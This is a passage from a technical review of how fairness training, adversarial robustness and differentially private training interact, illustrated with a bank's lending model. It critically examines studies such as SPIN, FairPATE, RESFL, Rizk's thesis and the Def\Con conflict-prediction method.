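2. For each weight in the network, multiply its value by the gradient of the loss and ignore the sign. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero.
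3. Find the weights with the highest scores for fairness and those with the highest scores for privacy.
4. Keep the weights that are on both lists, but leave out any that matter for the model's general abilities.
5. Set the remaining weights to zero.

Qian and colleagues call these weights "neurons", although each is a single number in the network. For Qwen2, they report relative gains of 12.2% in fairness awareness and 14.0% in privacy awareness, equal to 8.1 and 10.4 percentage points. SPIN raised both kinds of awareness in all four chatbots, but fine-tuning raised privacy awareness more than SPIN did in Mistral and Vicuna.

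It's not obvious why SPIN works. If a weight is important for answering both kinds of request well, removing it could easily make both worse. The score in step 2 doesn't account for the direction of the change, so some of the removed weights may have been making answers worse. The theory behind SPIN shows that removing what two internal representations share reduces their statistical dependence. Qian and colleagues measured such a reduction in all four models, but less dependence doesn't imply better answers. The evidence for SPIN is the improvement itself, which is in how chatbots respond to requests. It doesn't show that SPIN would narrow a gap between groups or stop a model from revealing its training data.

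### Compression

The bank might also compress a language model to make it cheaper to run, which can unintentionally change its fairness, adversarial robustness and privacy. *Decomposed Trust* studies low-rank compression, which replaces a large table of weights with the product of two smaller ones. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 table has 16.8 million weights. Replacing it with a 4,096 by 1,024 table and a 1,024 by 4,096 table halves that to 8.4 million, but their product can only approximate the original.

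*Decomposed Trust* tested versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 compressed with three methods. The published version reports that compression preserved the privacy of training data and generally improved adversarial robustness, but reduced fairness on the Adult dataset. The compressed models were also more likely to disclose personal details from a conversation. A bank that checked only for leaks of training data could miss this problem.

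The gain in robustness may be smaller than it sounds, because the measure is how far accuracy falls when someone alters the input. Suppose compression lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 75% on original sentences and from 60% to 55% on altered ones. The gap between original and altered sentences shrinks from 30 points to 20, so the compressed model counts as more robust, although it makes more mistakes on both. The bank would want to see the accuracies themselves to choose between the models.

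### Which effects researchers have measured

The table below shows which effects these studies measured in language models, leaving out the smaller network of Pruksachatkun and colleagues. "Not measured" means that no study in this section measured the effect. The two results for gender swapping in GPT-2 are nearly uninformative because the attack did worse than guessing. None of the studies tested how DP-SGD changes a language model's robustness, or whether robustness training makes it leak more. Increased leakage is the best-documented harm of adversarial training in image classifiers.

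| What changed | Fairness | Robustness | Leakage of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness training | Pawelczyk and colleagues: better | Not measured | Matzken and colleagues: attack too weak |
| Robustness training | Pruksachatkun and colleagues: better | Pawelczyk and colleagues, Pruksachatkun and colleagues: better | Not measured |
| Fine-tuning with DP-SGD | Hansen and colleagues: worse; Islam and colleagues: depends on the measure; Matzken and colleagues: little change; *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*: worse | Not measured | Pawelczyk and colleagues: less |
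| Fairness and robustness training | Pruksachatkun and colleagues: better | Pruksachatkun and colleagues: better on biographies, slightly worse on comments | Not measured |
| Fairness training and DP-SGD | Hansen and colleagues: better, but less accurate | Not measured | Matzken and colleagues: attack too weak |
| Robustness training and DP-SGD | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| All three | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
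| Pretraining with DP-SGD | Tenorio and colleagues: fewer stereotypes in one of four kinds of test | Not measured | Not measured |
| Fine-tuning for privacy awareness | Qian and colleagues: lower fairness awareness | Not measured | Not measured |
| Low-rank compression | *Decomposed Trust*: worse | *Decomposed Trust*: generally better | *Decomposed Trust*: no worse |

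## Putting all three into one training run

None of these language-model studies trained for fairness, robustness and privacy together. If the bank simply joined the three methods, each training step would go like this:

1. Draw a random batch, giving every record the same small chance of selection.
2. Alter each record in the batch by projected gradient descent against the current classifier.
3. For each record, add up the loss on the clean version, β times the loss on the altered version, and λ times a fairness penalty.
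4. Compute the gradient of this total for each record and clip it to length C.
5. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise proportional to C, and divide by the batch size.
6. Move the parameters a small step, and add the cost of the step to the running total for ε.

*Towards a Holistic Framework for Machine Learning Trustworthiness* (Rizk, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, describes and tests a very similar procedure. The details of steps 2 to 4 determine whether the privacy guarantee holds and whether the fairness penalty has any effect.

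### A penalty that depends on the whole batch

In DP-SGD, clipping limits a record's influence on the sum of gradients to C only if the record affects that sum solely through its own gradient. The usual parity penalties break this condition. One example is Rivas and Frank's q², where q is the gap between the groups' average predicted probabilities. Suppose the averages in a batch are 0.6 for group A and 0.3 for group B, so q is 0.3, and group B has two people, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. Removing the person with 0.5 lowers group B's average to 0.1 and raises q to 0.5. The gradient of q² is 2q times the gradient of q, so the fairness gradient of everyone in group A grows by two thirds. Clipping each person's contribution separately doesn't limit the total change to C, because removing one person also changes everyone else's contribution.

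The covariance of Zafar and colleagues is easier to handle. Each of its terms, (zᵢ − z̄) × d(xᵢ), involves only one record if the bank sets z̄, the share of people in group A, in advance. But minimising the signed covariance pushes the model to reverse the gap instead of closing it, and the usual fixes, squaring the covariance or taking its absolute value, depend on the whole batch again.

Rewriting q² avoids this problem. It is the largest value of 2wq − w² as w varies, reached at w = q. With w and the group sizes fixed, 2wq is a sum over records, so each record has its own gradient to clip. The bank can therefore alternate between updating the classifier with w fixed and updating w from a noisy measurement of the gap. Lowy, Razaviyayn and Gupta (2022), in *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning*, use the same kind of reformulation with a more general measure of how far predictions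 depend on group membership. They prove that their method converges even with small batches, although only to a point where the gradient is small, which may not be the best classifier. Jagielski and colleagues had earlier described private fair training as a game in which a "Learner" picks classifiers and an "Auditor" looks for unfairness, with noise added to the Auditor's gradients.

By default, both methods protect only people's group membership. Lowy and colleagues' basic version adds noise to the fairness gradients but not to the gradients of the ordinary loss, so it wouldn't protect a customer's income or repayment history. The variance of its noise is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the data, so the bank would need more noise if group B were smaller. Lowy and colleagues also give a version that protects every field.

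A simpler solution is to measure the gap on public data. *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier* (Yaghini, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called FairDP-SGD. The public records must show each person's group but don't need correct labels. Since DP-SGD has already made the current parameters private, applying them to public data causes no further privacy loss. The bank would have to find public records that resemble its own applicants.

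Even then, clipping can weaken the penalty. Rizk adds the public fairness gradient to each private record's gradient before clipping, and describes FairDP-SGD as doing the same. Suppose a record's loss gradient has length 4 and points east, and the fairness gradient has length 1 and points north. Clipping their sum to length 1 shrinks the northward component from 1 to about 0.24. If the bank instead added the public gradient once, after the clipping and noise, that gradient would keep its full strength without weakening privacy.

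Balancing the training data beforehand may look like an easy alternative, but it weakens the privacy guarantee. Yaghini and colleagues study a filter that drops records until the gap between two groups is at most γ. If the training procedure alone guarantees ε, they prove a guarantee of only Kε for the filter and training together, where

K = 2 + ⌈2γ/(1 − γ)⌉

and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. K is 2 for exact parity and 3 for any tolerance up to a third. The loss arises because one person's record can affect which other records the filter keeps.

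*FairDP* (Tran, 2023) is designed for fairness and privacy, but not robustness. It trains a private model for each group separately and gradually merges them, which avoids comparing groups inside a gradient and gives a statistical limit on the final model's unfairness. Tran reports that fairness measures improved by more than 65% on average over existing methods, with an average loss of usefulness below 4%.

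### Several versions of one record

If the bank treated each altered record as a new record, removing one customer would remove two gradients, each of length up to C, so the noise would have to double to keep the same ε. With seven altered copies per customer, the noise would have to be eight times as large.

Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023), in *Augment then Smooth*, avoid this by averaging the gradients of all versions of a record before clipping:

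clip( (1/(K + 1)) × Σ ∇L(θ, xᵢʲ, yᵢ) )

Here K is the number of altered copies (not the K in the previous formula), and the sum runs from the original, j = 0, to the last copy, j = K. One customer contributes at most C however many copies there are, so the copies don't weaken the privacy guarantee. A weighted sum is equally safe, because clipping comes after the weighting and limits the result whatever β is. Rizk's warning that badly chosen weights could break the guarantee therefore doesn't apply here.

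Each altered copy of a record must depend only on that record and the current private parameters. Rivas and Frank's shortcut of altering all the records once, against an ordinary model, would undermine the privacy guarantee. That model was trained on every customer's record without privacy protection, so each altered record could carry information about other people.

Wu and colleagues measure robustness with randomised smoothing, which works at prediction time. The classifier looks at many copies of an input, each with random noise of size σ, and gives the most common answer. If that answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂, no change to the input shorter than

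r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, r is 0.64. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right with a guarantee out to a chosen distance.

Standard private training gave poor certified accuracy. Training on noisy copies as well raised it on CIFAR-10 to as much as 2.5 times that of the leading earlier method, for the same privacy guarantee. This is good evidence that a model can be both private and robust, but Wu and colleagues didn't measure fairness. Making copies with random noise also takes much less computation than making adversarial ones. An adversarial copy made in ten steps needs ten extra gradient computations, and DP-SGD is already slow because it computes a separate gradient for every record.

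### Extra weight that clipping removes

Many fairness methods give more weight to a group that the classifier fits badly. If a record in that group has a gradient of length 4, doubling its weight makes the length 8, but clipping with a limit of 1 reduces the length to 1 in both cases. The extra weight affects only records with gradients below the limit, which are mostly the ones the classifier already fits well.

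The bank could apply the weight after clipping instead. Each record in group B could then contribute up to 2, so the noise would have to double. In the earlier batch, 90 gradients from group A add up to 45 and ten clipped gradients from group B add up to 10. Doubling B's weight raises its total to 20 and its share from 18% to 31%. But with twice the noise, B's signal is no stronger relative to the noise than before, and A's is only half as strong. The bank would get the same result by halving A's weight and leaving the noise alone, so the classifier would learn less about group A and no more about group B.

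When Hansen and colleagues combined DP-SGD with Group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss, the gap on blog posts was much narrower than with DP-SGD alone. This seems to contradict the cancellation, but the way clipping treats decreases in weight may partly explain it. Clipping cancels increases, but a large enough decrease still has an effect. For example, a weight of 0.1 shortens a gradient of length 4 to 0.4, which is below the clipping limit. A method that divides a fixed total weight among groups can therefore still change the balance by reducing some groups' weights. Hansen and colleagues instead attribute their result to the similarity between privacy noise and ordinary regularisation, and both explanations may be right. In either case, weights that depend on the groups' losses also depend on private records, so the bank would have to include the measurement of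 those losses in its privacy accounting.

### The cost of tuning

The bank also has to choose a penalty weight, a perturbation radius and a noise level. Trying every combination of five values for each takes 125 training runs. One private run on chest X-rays took Berrada and colleagues 42 hours. At that rate, 125 runs would take about seven months on one chip, and adversarial training would add to that.

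If the bank published all 125 classifiers, each trained on the same customers with ε = 2, simple addition would give a combined ε of 250, which is useless as a guarantee. Publishing only the best one reveals far less, but its ε of 2 still doesn't include the information leaked by choosing between runs.

Tuning on public data for a similar task would avoid the leak. Yaghini and colleagues compared frontiers for UTKFace and FairFace, using the same task (recognising gender) and protected attribute (race) for both. The frontiers had very similar shapes, although the accuracies differed. The shapes were different on other tasks, so the bank would need public data on something close to lending.

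### Weights, limits and fines

The simplest way to balance several losses is to minimise a weighted sum, but this can miss a good compromise. Suppose the bank can choose between three classifiers:

| Classifier | First loss | Second loss |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Right | 1 | 0 |

No classifier beats the middle one on both losses, so it is on the Pareto frontier. With a weight of w on the first loss and 1 − w on the second, the totals for the left, middle and right classifiers are 1 − w, 0.6 and w. Either w or 1 − w is always 0.5 or less, so the middle classifier never has the lowest total. If the bank instead minimises the second loss subject to a limit of 0.7 on the first, it chooses the middle classifier, because the limit excludes the right-hand one and the middle one has a lower second loss than the left-hand one.

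Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, note that weighted sums can recover the whole frontier if every loss is convex (bowl-shaped), but otherwise perhaps only part of it. Neural network losses generally aren't convex. Tossing a coin between the left and right classifiers for each applicant would give average losses of 0.5 and 0.5, better than the middle classifier's. Jagielski and colleagues allow such random mixtures. However, a bank might struggle to defend a lending decision that depended on a coin toss, and mixing doesn't average the two classifiers' privacy, because the bank would be using both.

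A limit such as Rivas and Frank's is also easier to discuss than a weight. The bank's lawyers can have a view on whether a 5-point parity gap is acceptable, but not on whether λ should be 0.3. The difficulty is to enforce the limit without using more private data. FairPATE, the other method in the 2023 paper by Yaghini and colleagues, does this as follows:

1. Split the private records into separate parts and train a "teacher" classifier on each.
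2. Let the teachers vote on the label of a public record, and add noise to the votes.
3. If too few teachers agree, give no label, because close votes cost more privacy.
4. If the label would push the parity gap among the labels given so far above the limit γ, withhold it.
5. Train a "student" classifier on the public records that received labels, and release only the student.

For each group, the fairness check begins only after a minimum number of labels. It uses noisy votes and public records, so it costs no additional privacy. The student applies the same check to new cases, which means that it refuses to answer some of them. FairDP-SGD has this filter too. In the results for UTKFace, the last column multiplies accuracy by the share of cases answered:

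| Method | ε | Parity gap (points) | Accuracy on answered cases (%) | Cases answered (%) | Correct answers among all cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairPATE | 8.65 | 1 | 83.8 | 78 | 65 |
| FairDP-SGD | 8 | 1 | 81.2 | 72 | 58 |
| FairPATE | 10 | 20 | 82.9 | 97 | 80 |
| FairDP-SGD | 10 | 10 | 81.3 | 96 | 78 |
| FairPATE | 2 | 13 | 74.0 | 98 | 73 |
| FairDP-SGD | 2 | 15 | 75.3 | 99 | 75 |

FairPATE looks slightly more accurate at a 1-point gap than at a 20-point gap, but at 1 point it leaves more than a fifth of cases undecided. A bank can't leave applicants without a decision, so staff would have to handle these cases, and their decisions could reopen the gap. The outcome can also depend on the order in which people apply. Yaghini and colleagues conclude that FairPATE performs better than FairDP-SGD, but on coloured digits at a 1-point gap, FairDP-SGD reached nearly the same accuracy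 with an ε of 1.0, compared with 2.88 for FairPATE.

The bank may not be the one to set the limits. In the regulation games of the 2024 paper, one regulator sets a maximum parity gap and another a maximum ε, and a company that builds models minimises

error + λ₁ × C₁ × max(0, gap − limit) + λ₂ × C₂ × max(0, ε − limit)

C₁ and C₂ set the size of the fines, and λ₁ and λ₂ convert them into the company's terms. A large enough fine can act as a limit. In the three-classifier example, suppose the company minimises the second loss plus a fine of C times any excess of the first loss over 0.7. From left to right, the totals are 1, 0.6 and 0.3C. If C is 1, the company chooses the right-hand classifier and pays the fine. If C is above 2, it chooses the middle one.

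Yaghini and colleagues simulate the game by giving all the players an estimated frontier. The players take turns moving along it in the direction that suits them. After each turn, the simulation trains a new model at the chosen point and updates the frontier. Without fines, the company ended up breaking at least one limit in all four games they ran. Suitable fines eliminated the violations of the fairness limit without reducing accuracy, although the models answered fewer cases.

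When the company moved first instead of the regulators, its models were on average 5 points more accurate and answered 5 points more of the cases. The parity gap was only 2 points wider, but ε was 4 higher. These results come from simulations on face photographs with assumed values for the company's preferences, so they support having regulators move first more strongly than they support any particular fine. A privacy regulator would also need access to the training procedure, because ε is very hard to estimate from a finished model. The simulations didn't include robustness, although the framework could.

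### Which attempts cover all three goals

Rizk's thesis both trains for and measures fairness, robustness and privacy. Two systems from 2026 appear to come close. Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan (2026), in *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy*, train classifiers on tabular data to equalise approval rates and hide people's gender. Wasif, Moore and Cho (2026), in *RESFL*, train a detector of people in street scenes across several computers. The table compares them with two methods described above:

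| Work | Fairness | Robustness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rizk | Trained | Trained, against adversarial examples | Guaranteed, ε = 2 |
| Ekanayake and colleagues | Trained | Neither trained nor measured | Trained to hide gender, no guarantee |
| Wasif and colleagues | Trained | Measured, against malicious participants | Trained to hide skin tone, no guarantee |
| FairPATE | Trained | Neither trained nor measured | Guaranteed |
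| Wu and colleagues | Neither trained nor measured | Trained and certified | Guaranteed |

### A search over four objectives

In 2025, Cresswell recommended multi-objective optimisation for future work, which looks for a set of good compromises instead of a single one. Rizk had tried it in 2024, with accuracy, robustness, fairness and privacy as the four objectives.

The data were 50,000 handwritten digits in red or green, with colour as the protected attribute. Rizk treated 512 of the training images as public and measured the parity gap on them. The attack used ten steps of 0.01 with a limit of 0.1, so unlike Rivas and Frank's training attack it could cover its full stated distance. Each run lasted 20 passes through the data and ended at ε = 2. Rizk compared five ways of balancing the losses:

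- Fixed penalties, as in the procedure at the start of this section, with β and λ between 0.5 and 5.
- Weighted sums, with positive weights that add up to 1.
- Pareto MTL and EPO, which recompute the weights at every step from the gradients of the separate losses.
- COSMOS, which gives the network the weights as an extra input, so that one network can serve many compromises.

Rizk scored each method by hypervolume, the volume between its frontier and a bad reference point, here a loss of 3 on each of three measures. A larger volume means a better frontier. The other figures below are the best that any of a method's models achieved, so they needn't come from the same model. The last column is the volume each method would have if a single model had its best clean loss, best loss under attack and best parity gap:

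| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Parity gap (points) | Hypervolume | Hypervolume with all three best losses in one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalties | 89.5 | 55.1 | 16.7 | 4.841 | 4.841 |
| Weighted sums | 92.8 | 61.4 | 8.8 | 5.470 | 5.470 |
| Pareto MTL | 86.5 | 56.5 | 9.1 | 5.041 | 5.041 |
| EPO | 91.8 | 59.0 | 16.1 | 5.132 | 5.135 |
| COSMOS | 89.3 | 57.1 | 9.2 | 5.248 | 5.249 |

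The last two columns are almost identical, so for every method some model must have come close to the best value on all three losses at once. Rizk reports a four-way trade-off, but these volumes suggest little trade-off between accuracy, robustness and fairness. The clear trade-off is between those three and privacy, because longer training improved them but used up more ε. Rizk does report one sign that fairness and robustness conflict. When fairness was added to the training goals, the smallest effect of an attack on the network's outputs, measured by a standard distance between probabilities, rose from about 0.020 to 0.025.

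The dataset was an easy test for fairness because a digit's colour is unrelated to which digit it is. A perfect classifier would ignore colour, whereas in the bank's data the groups repay at different rates. The parity measure may also be mostly noise. Rizk took the largest gap over the ten digits in each batch of validation images and averaged these gaps over batches. If a batch had 128 images, half of each colour, a classifier that ignored colour would still show a largest gap of about 10 points by chance, which is more than the best gap in the table, 8.8.

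Rizk concludes that multi-objective methods beat fixed penalties. But the best of these methods was the simplest, weighted sums, which is itself a set of fixed penalties with a different range of weights. In the fixed-penalty runs, β and λ were never below 0.5, so clean accuracy couldn't get most of the weight, which may be why those runs did worse.

The ε for Pareto MTL and EPO is also uncertain. To choose their weights privately, Rizk clips each loss's gradient and adds noise to it separately. Two noisy gradients from the same customers reveal more than one does, and the noise would have to be about 1.4 times as large to compensate. Rizk reports one noise level, about 0.79, for all the methods, so the true ε may be above 2 for these two.

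Rizk saved the classifier after every pass, which gave 20 levels of privacy, enough to draw a frontier from one run. A bank that copied this would have to decide when to stop before looking at the results, because if it compared all 20 classifiers and then released an early one, its choice would depend on the whole run and it couldn't claim that classifier's smaller ε. The thesis has no non-private models for comparison and no membership inference attacks, so it can't show whether privacy made the other two goals harder to reach.

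### Hiding the group in place of a guarantee

Ekanayake and colleagues use three networks. The first turns each record into a new set of numbers, the second uses them to predict the outcome, and the third tries to guess the person's gender from them. The first network minimises

α × prediction loss + β × (failure to confuse the third network) + γ × parity gap

with α + β + γ = 1. To measure privacy, they train a separate attacker to guess gender from the final scores. On Adult, accuracy was 83.2%, the parity gap was 1.6 points, and the attacker was right 67.2% of the time.

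This kind of privacy overlaps heavily with fairness. If the scores contained no information about gender, approval rates would be equal for men and women. But equal approval rates don't ensure that the scores hide gender. A classifier that gave every approved man a score of 0.61 and every approved woman 0.62 could have a parity gap of zero and still reveal their genders. Neither property determines whether someone could find out that a customer's record was in the training data. The system doesn't guarantee protection against this, and Ekanayake and colleagues didn't test membership inference.

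They treat an attack accuracy of 50% as ideal, which is the wrong benchmark for unbalanced data. In COMPAS, 80.9% of the people are men, so always guessing "man" would be right about 81% of the time. Their attacker was right only 54.8% of the time, which reflects a weak attacker more than it reflects privacy. In Adult, about two thirds of the people are men, so the attacker's 67.2% accuracy is roughly what constant guessing would achieve, and the method does seem to hide gender from this attack.

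Other results are less convincing. On MEPS, a dataset on health spending, the parity gap was 12.6 points, wider than the 11.9-point gap in the original labels. In a test of different weights, some classifiers were 100% accurate on COMPAS and German credit, compared with 67% and 82% in the main results. Nobody can predict re-arrest perfectly from such data, so this test probably contains an error. The formula and the discussion of the test also differ on which of β and γ controls privacy.

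Ekanayake and colleagues tune the weights automatically in 50 training runs, and report that this is 16 to more than 50 times faster than trying 21 values of each weight, or 9,261 combinations. But the weights have to add up to 1, and only 231 of those combinations do, so a sensible grid would be about 40 times smaller. That removes most of the advantage. The tuning rule is meant to raise the weight on whichever loss is largest. But it uses Adam, a standard optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of its gradient. With steady gradients, all three weights would move by about the same amount, regardless of which loss was largest.

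Wasif and colleagues use federated learning, in which several computers train on their own data and send only parameter updates to a central server. Their main experiment splits 32,000 photographs of people with ten levels of skin tone among four computers. As in the tabular system, a second network learns to predict the protected attribute, and the detector learns to prevent this. For fairness, each computer also reports how unevenly the detector's uncertainty is spread across skin tones, and the server weights its update in proportion to e^(−2u), where u is the reported unevenness. A computer with u = 0.1 gets about 2.2 times the weight of one with u = 0.5.

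The table compares this with plain averaging of the updates, and with plain averaging plus DP-SGD at ε = 1. Detection quality is mean average precision, a score for finding and locating objects correctly. In the last row, some of the computers deliberately send harmful updates:

| | Plain averaging | With DP-SGD | RESFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection quality (%) | 63.8 | 46.1 | 66.5 |
| Equal opportunity gap (points) | 23.6 | 28.8 | 19.6 |
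| Deviation from equal rates of favourable outcomes | 0.216 | 0.395 | 0.229 |
| Success of membership inference (%) | 33.4 | 23.6 | 20.9 |
| Success in guessing skin tone (%) | 44.3 | 26.3 | 18.3 |
| Relative loss of quality under malicious updates (%) | 31.3 | 31.0 | 16.9 |

RESFL did better than plain averaging on every row except the third, which is a ratio-based measure related to the parity gap. It also resisted these particular attacks better than DP-SGD, while detecting people far better. But Wasif and colleagues say they don't claim differential privacy, so a stronger attack might reveal much more. "Robustness" here means resistance to participants who sabotage training. The server helps by ignoring computers whose detectors score too low on a validation test, but nobody trained or tested the detector against adversarial examples.

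Their test of different weights suggests that the two trained goals conflict. With the fairness weight at 0.1, raising the privacy weight from 0.01 to 1 cut the success of membership inference from 20.9% to 11.8%. But the equal opportunity gap widened from 19.6 points to 41.5, and detection quality fell from 66.5% to 58.4%. The size of the increase in the gap is uncertain because the same table lists the final pair of weights a second time with a gap of 26.3 points, though that is still wider than 19.6.

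## Predicting which combinations will conflict

Properly testing the combinations of three goals requires training eight models, even with only one strength per goal, and five goals would require 32. The bank could save a lot of computing if it could tell in advance which combinations were likely to fail.

### Overfitting and memorisation

In *SoK*, Duddu and colleagues conjecture that overfitting and memorisation lie behind side effects. They measure overfitting as accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record i:

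Pr(correct on i after training with i) − Pr(correct on i after training without i)

If a bank's classifier would classify a customer correctly 95% of the time when trained on her record and 40% of the time when trained without it, her memorisation score is 0.55. A model can memorise a few odd records without overfitting, and it can overfit without memorising, for example when the new data are noisier than the training data.

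Duddu and colleagues then list factors that tend to rise or fall with overfitting or memorisation. The three regularisers shift the main ones as follows, where "stable features" are those that go on predicting the label when the data change:

| Factor | Adversarial training | DP-SGD | Fairness training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in behaviour between training records and new ones | Larger | Smaller | Not listed |
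| Difference in behaviour between groups | Not listed | Not listed | Smaller |
| Distance of training records from the decision boundary | Larger | Smaller | Smaller |
| Smoothness of the loss | Smoother | Less smooth | Not listed |
| Reliance on stable features | More | More | More |

To predict a side effect, the bank would look for factors linked to both the regulariser and the risk. For example, fairness training moves records closer to the boundary, and records near the boundary are easier to attack, so fairness training should make a classifier easier to fool. When the factors disagree, someone with expert knowledge decides which matters most. Applying this method to the six possible side effects among the three goals gives:

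| Regulariser and risk | Factors suggesting more risk | Factors suggesting less risk | Experiments so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness training, adversarial examples | Distance from boundary | None | Mixed |
| Fairness training, membership inference | Distance from boundary | Stable features | Mixed |
| Adversarial training, membership inference | Training records against new ones, network size | Distance from boundary, stable features, amount of data, rare classes | Usually more |
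| Adversarial training, unfairness | None | Rare classes | Often more |
| DP-SGD, adversarial examples | Distance from boundary, smoothness | Rare classes | Mixed |
| DP-SGD, unfairness | None | Rare classes | Often more |

The factors predict the wrong direction of change in unfairness for both adversarial training and DP-SGD. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover these two cases, because the only shared factor concerns rare classes, and people in rare classes needn't belong to a minority group. This factor also means something different from the others. Its entry for DP-SGD records that private training protects rare classes less well, although private training doesn't change how many rare classes there are.

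Four factors suggest that adversarial training reduces leakage, and two suggest that it increases leakage. The method correctly predicts an increase only because Duddu and colleagues say that most inference attacks depend on how differently a model treats training records and new ones. Their evidence that adversarial training increases this difference is the study by Song and colleagues that found the leakage, so the prediction isn't independent of that finding.

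The conjecture explains leakage much better than it explains unequal accuracy. Duddu and colleagues link discrimination to greater memorisation of minority groups, but DP-SGD reduces memorisation and often lowers accuracy for small groups. A classifier may need to memorise some unusual records to get them right. In Xu and colleagues' example of two clouds of points, adversarial training widens the accuracy gap between classes even though the thresholds come from the exact distributions, with no training sample to overfit or memorise.

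### Two new predictions

Duddu and colleagues tested two side effects that they had found no earlier work on, choosing ones for which they already had code. They predicted that fairness training would make it harder to reconstruct a person's record from the model's output, because it makes outputs more alike across groups. They trained small networks on census data with ten input fields, then trained an attacker to reconstruct the records from the outputs. Fairness training raised the attacker's average reconstruction error from 0.85 to 0.95. With 20 or 30 fields, it made almost no difference, as they had also predicted.

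The attacker in this test reconstructs records that people submit to the finished model, not records from its training data. The result fits the idea that fair outputs reveal less about a person, but it provides little evidence about memorisation. Fairness training also lowered accuracy from 84% to 78%, and records may be harder to reconstruct from less informative outputs, whatever made them less informative.

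Duddu and colleagues also predicted that explanations of a model's decisions would reveal facts about its training data as a whole, such as the share of women. An attacker who saw only explanations tried to tell models trained on 50% women from models trained on other proportions, and did better than guessing for most of those proportions. This shows that explanations leak such facts, but not that they add to what the predictions already reveal, which the researchers didn't set out to test.

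The details of this experiment fit the framework less well. With one type of explanation, the attack's accuracy fell from 81% with 15 input fields to 66% with 25 and 50% with 35, and Duddu and colleagues conclude that more fields make the attack harder. But in a later test of the same network and proportions, the reported accuracy was 70%, and the listed number of parameters implies 42 fields. Accuracy rose again with the other two types of explanation too.

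Random guessing would get both directions right a quarter of the time, so two successes are only modest support for the method. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the framework shows correlation, not causation.

### Questions to ask about two defences

In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu and colleagues predict conflicts with a short series of questions, which they call Def\Con. It works for any pair of existing defences that the bank would use without modification:

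1. Do both defences act at the same stage (before, during or after training)? If yes, go to question 2. If no, go to question 3.
2. Does the later defence make global changes, meaning changes to the whole model or to every training record? If yes, the defences conflict, because the later one overrides the earlier one. If it changes only some records or predictions, or nothing at all, they don't conflict.
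3. Does the earlier defence rely on a risk, as an ownership mark made from a hidden trigger does? If no, they don't conflict. If yes, go to question 4.
4. Does the later defence reduce that risk, either on purpose or as a side effect? If yes, they conflict. If no, they don't.

They compare Def\Con with a simpler rule, that defences conflict only if they act at the same stage. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of working combinations and the share of conflicts that a rule identifies correctly. The table adds a rule that never predicts a conflict:

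| | Never a conflict | Same-stage rule | Def\Con |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 combinations from earlier research, correct | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Balanced accuracy (%) | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| 30 new combinations, correct | 22 | 16 | 27 |
| Balanced accuracy (%) | 50 | 36 | 81 |

According to the paper's text, the same-stage rule gave 18 correct answers on the new combinations, but the detailed counts add up to 16. Adjusting the defences' settings removed one of the conflicts that Def\Con had missed, which raised Def\Con's balanced accuracy to 86%.

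The same-stage rule is a weak baseline because it does worse than never predicting a conflict. The 90% figure also does not come from an independent test, because Duddu and colleagues refined Def\Con using earlier research. The 30 new combinations are a better test, but all five conflicts that Def\Con correctly predicted there pair a watermark with a defence against hidden triggers. In most of these tests, both the watermark and the trigger that the defence had to remove were small white patches, so the defence could hardly work without also removing the watermark.

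Def\Con failed to predict three conflicts among the new combinations, two of which involve regularisers that the bank cares about. When Duddu and colleagues removed some parameters from an adversarially trained face classifier to defend against hidden triggers, its robust accuracy fell from 37% to zero. They also found that fairness training stopped a method for recognising stolen models from working, and they suspect this was because the training moved the decision boundary, which the method relies on. Neither conflict fits the two causes of conflict that Def\Con is based on.

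### The questions applied to the bank's three methods

A fairness penalty, adversarial training and DP-SGD all act during training, and Duddu and colleagues classify all three as global changes. The answers to questions 1 and 2 are therefore "yes" for every pair in either order, so Def\Con predicts that every pair conflicts. For three defences at the same stage, Def\Con searches for an order in which no neighbouring pair conflicts. No such order exists here, so it also rejects the combination of all three.

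Duddu and colleagues left out all ten pairs in which both defences act during training, including the bank's three. None of the combinations they tested led to a "yes" on question 2, so their accuracy figures don't cover that answer, which decides the bank's case. They also tested some sets of three defences, but none contained more than one of the bank's methods.

The prediction may not hold if the bank minimises one loss that includes both goals. The argument for question 2 is that a network trained for one goal and then for another may forget the first, but here the network is trained for both at once. Rivas and Frank trained networks this way for robustness and parity, which halved the parity gap but made the networks slightly less accurate under attack than adversarial training alone. By the strict standard that Duddu and colleagues use, this is a conflict because the combination does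 worse on one measure than a single defence, though a bank might still be pleased with the result.

For robustness and privacy, Duddu and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Hayes, Balle and Kumar, which found that combining adversarial training with DP-SGD made models generalise worse. They also list several methods that combine the two successfully by changing one or both. So despite Def\Con's prediction of a conflict, the bank may still be able to combine them, but it shouldn't expect the standard versions to work together unchanged.

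Moving one method to another stage changes Def\Con's prediction. If the bank trained for robustness or privacy and then adjusted the approval thresholds for each group, Def\Con would predict no conflict, because neither earlier method relies on a risk. Moving fairness before training can weaken the privacy guarantee. Yaghini and colleagues proved that balancing the groups beforehand can multiply ε by two or more, contrary to Duddu and colleagues' claim that changing the training data doesn't use up any of the guarantee.

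### Measuring side effects with Amulet

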